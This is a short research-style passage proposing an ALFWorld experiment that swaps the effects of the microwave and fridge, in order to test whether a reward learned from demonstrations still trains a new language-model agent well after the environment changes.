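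No published experiment appears to learn a reward from demonstrations, change how users, tools or software respond, and then train a new language model on that reward. Villin and colleagues measured losses under unseen dynamics, but in small simulated environments without language models. Researchers could start with ALFWorld by making the microwave cool things and the fridge heat them. They could then train a new agent on the reward learned before the change and compare its success rate with that of an agent trained on actual success in the altered game.

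The result is hard to predict because a language model's state includes the history of the game. After one failed attempt, that history would include the mug coming out of the microwave cold, and the reward model could score the next command accordingly. In a small grid, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't use this kind of history.
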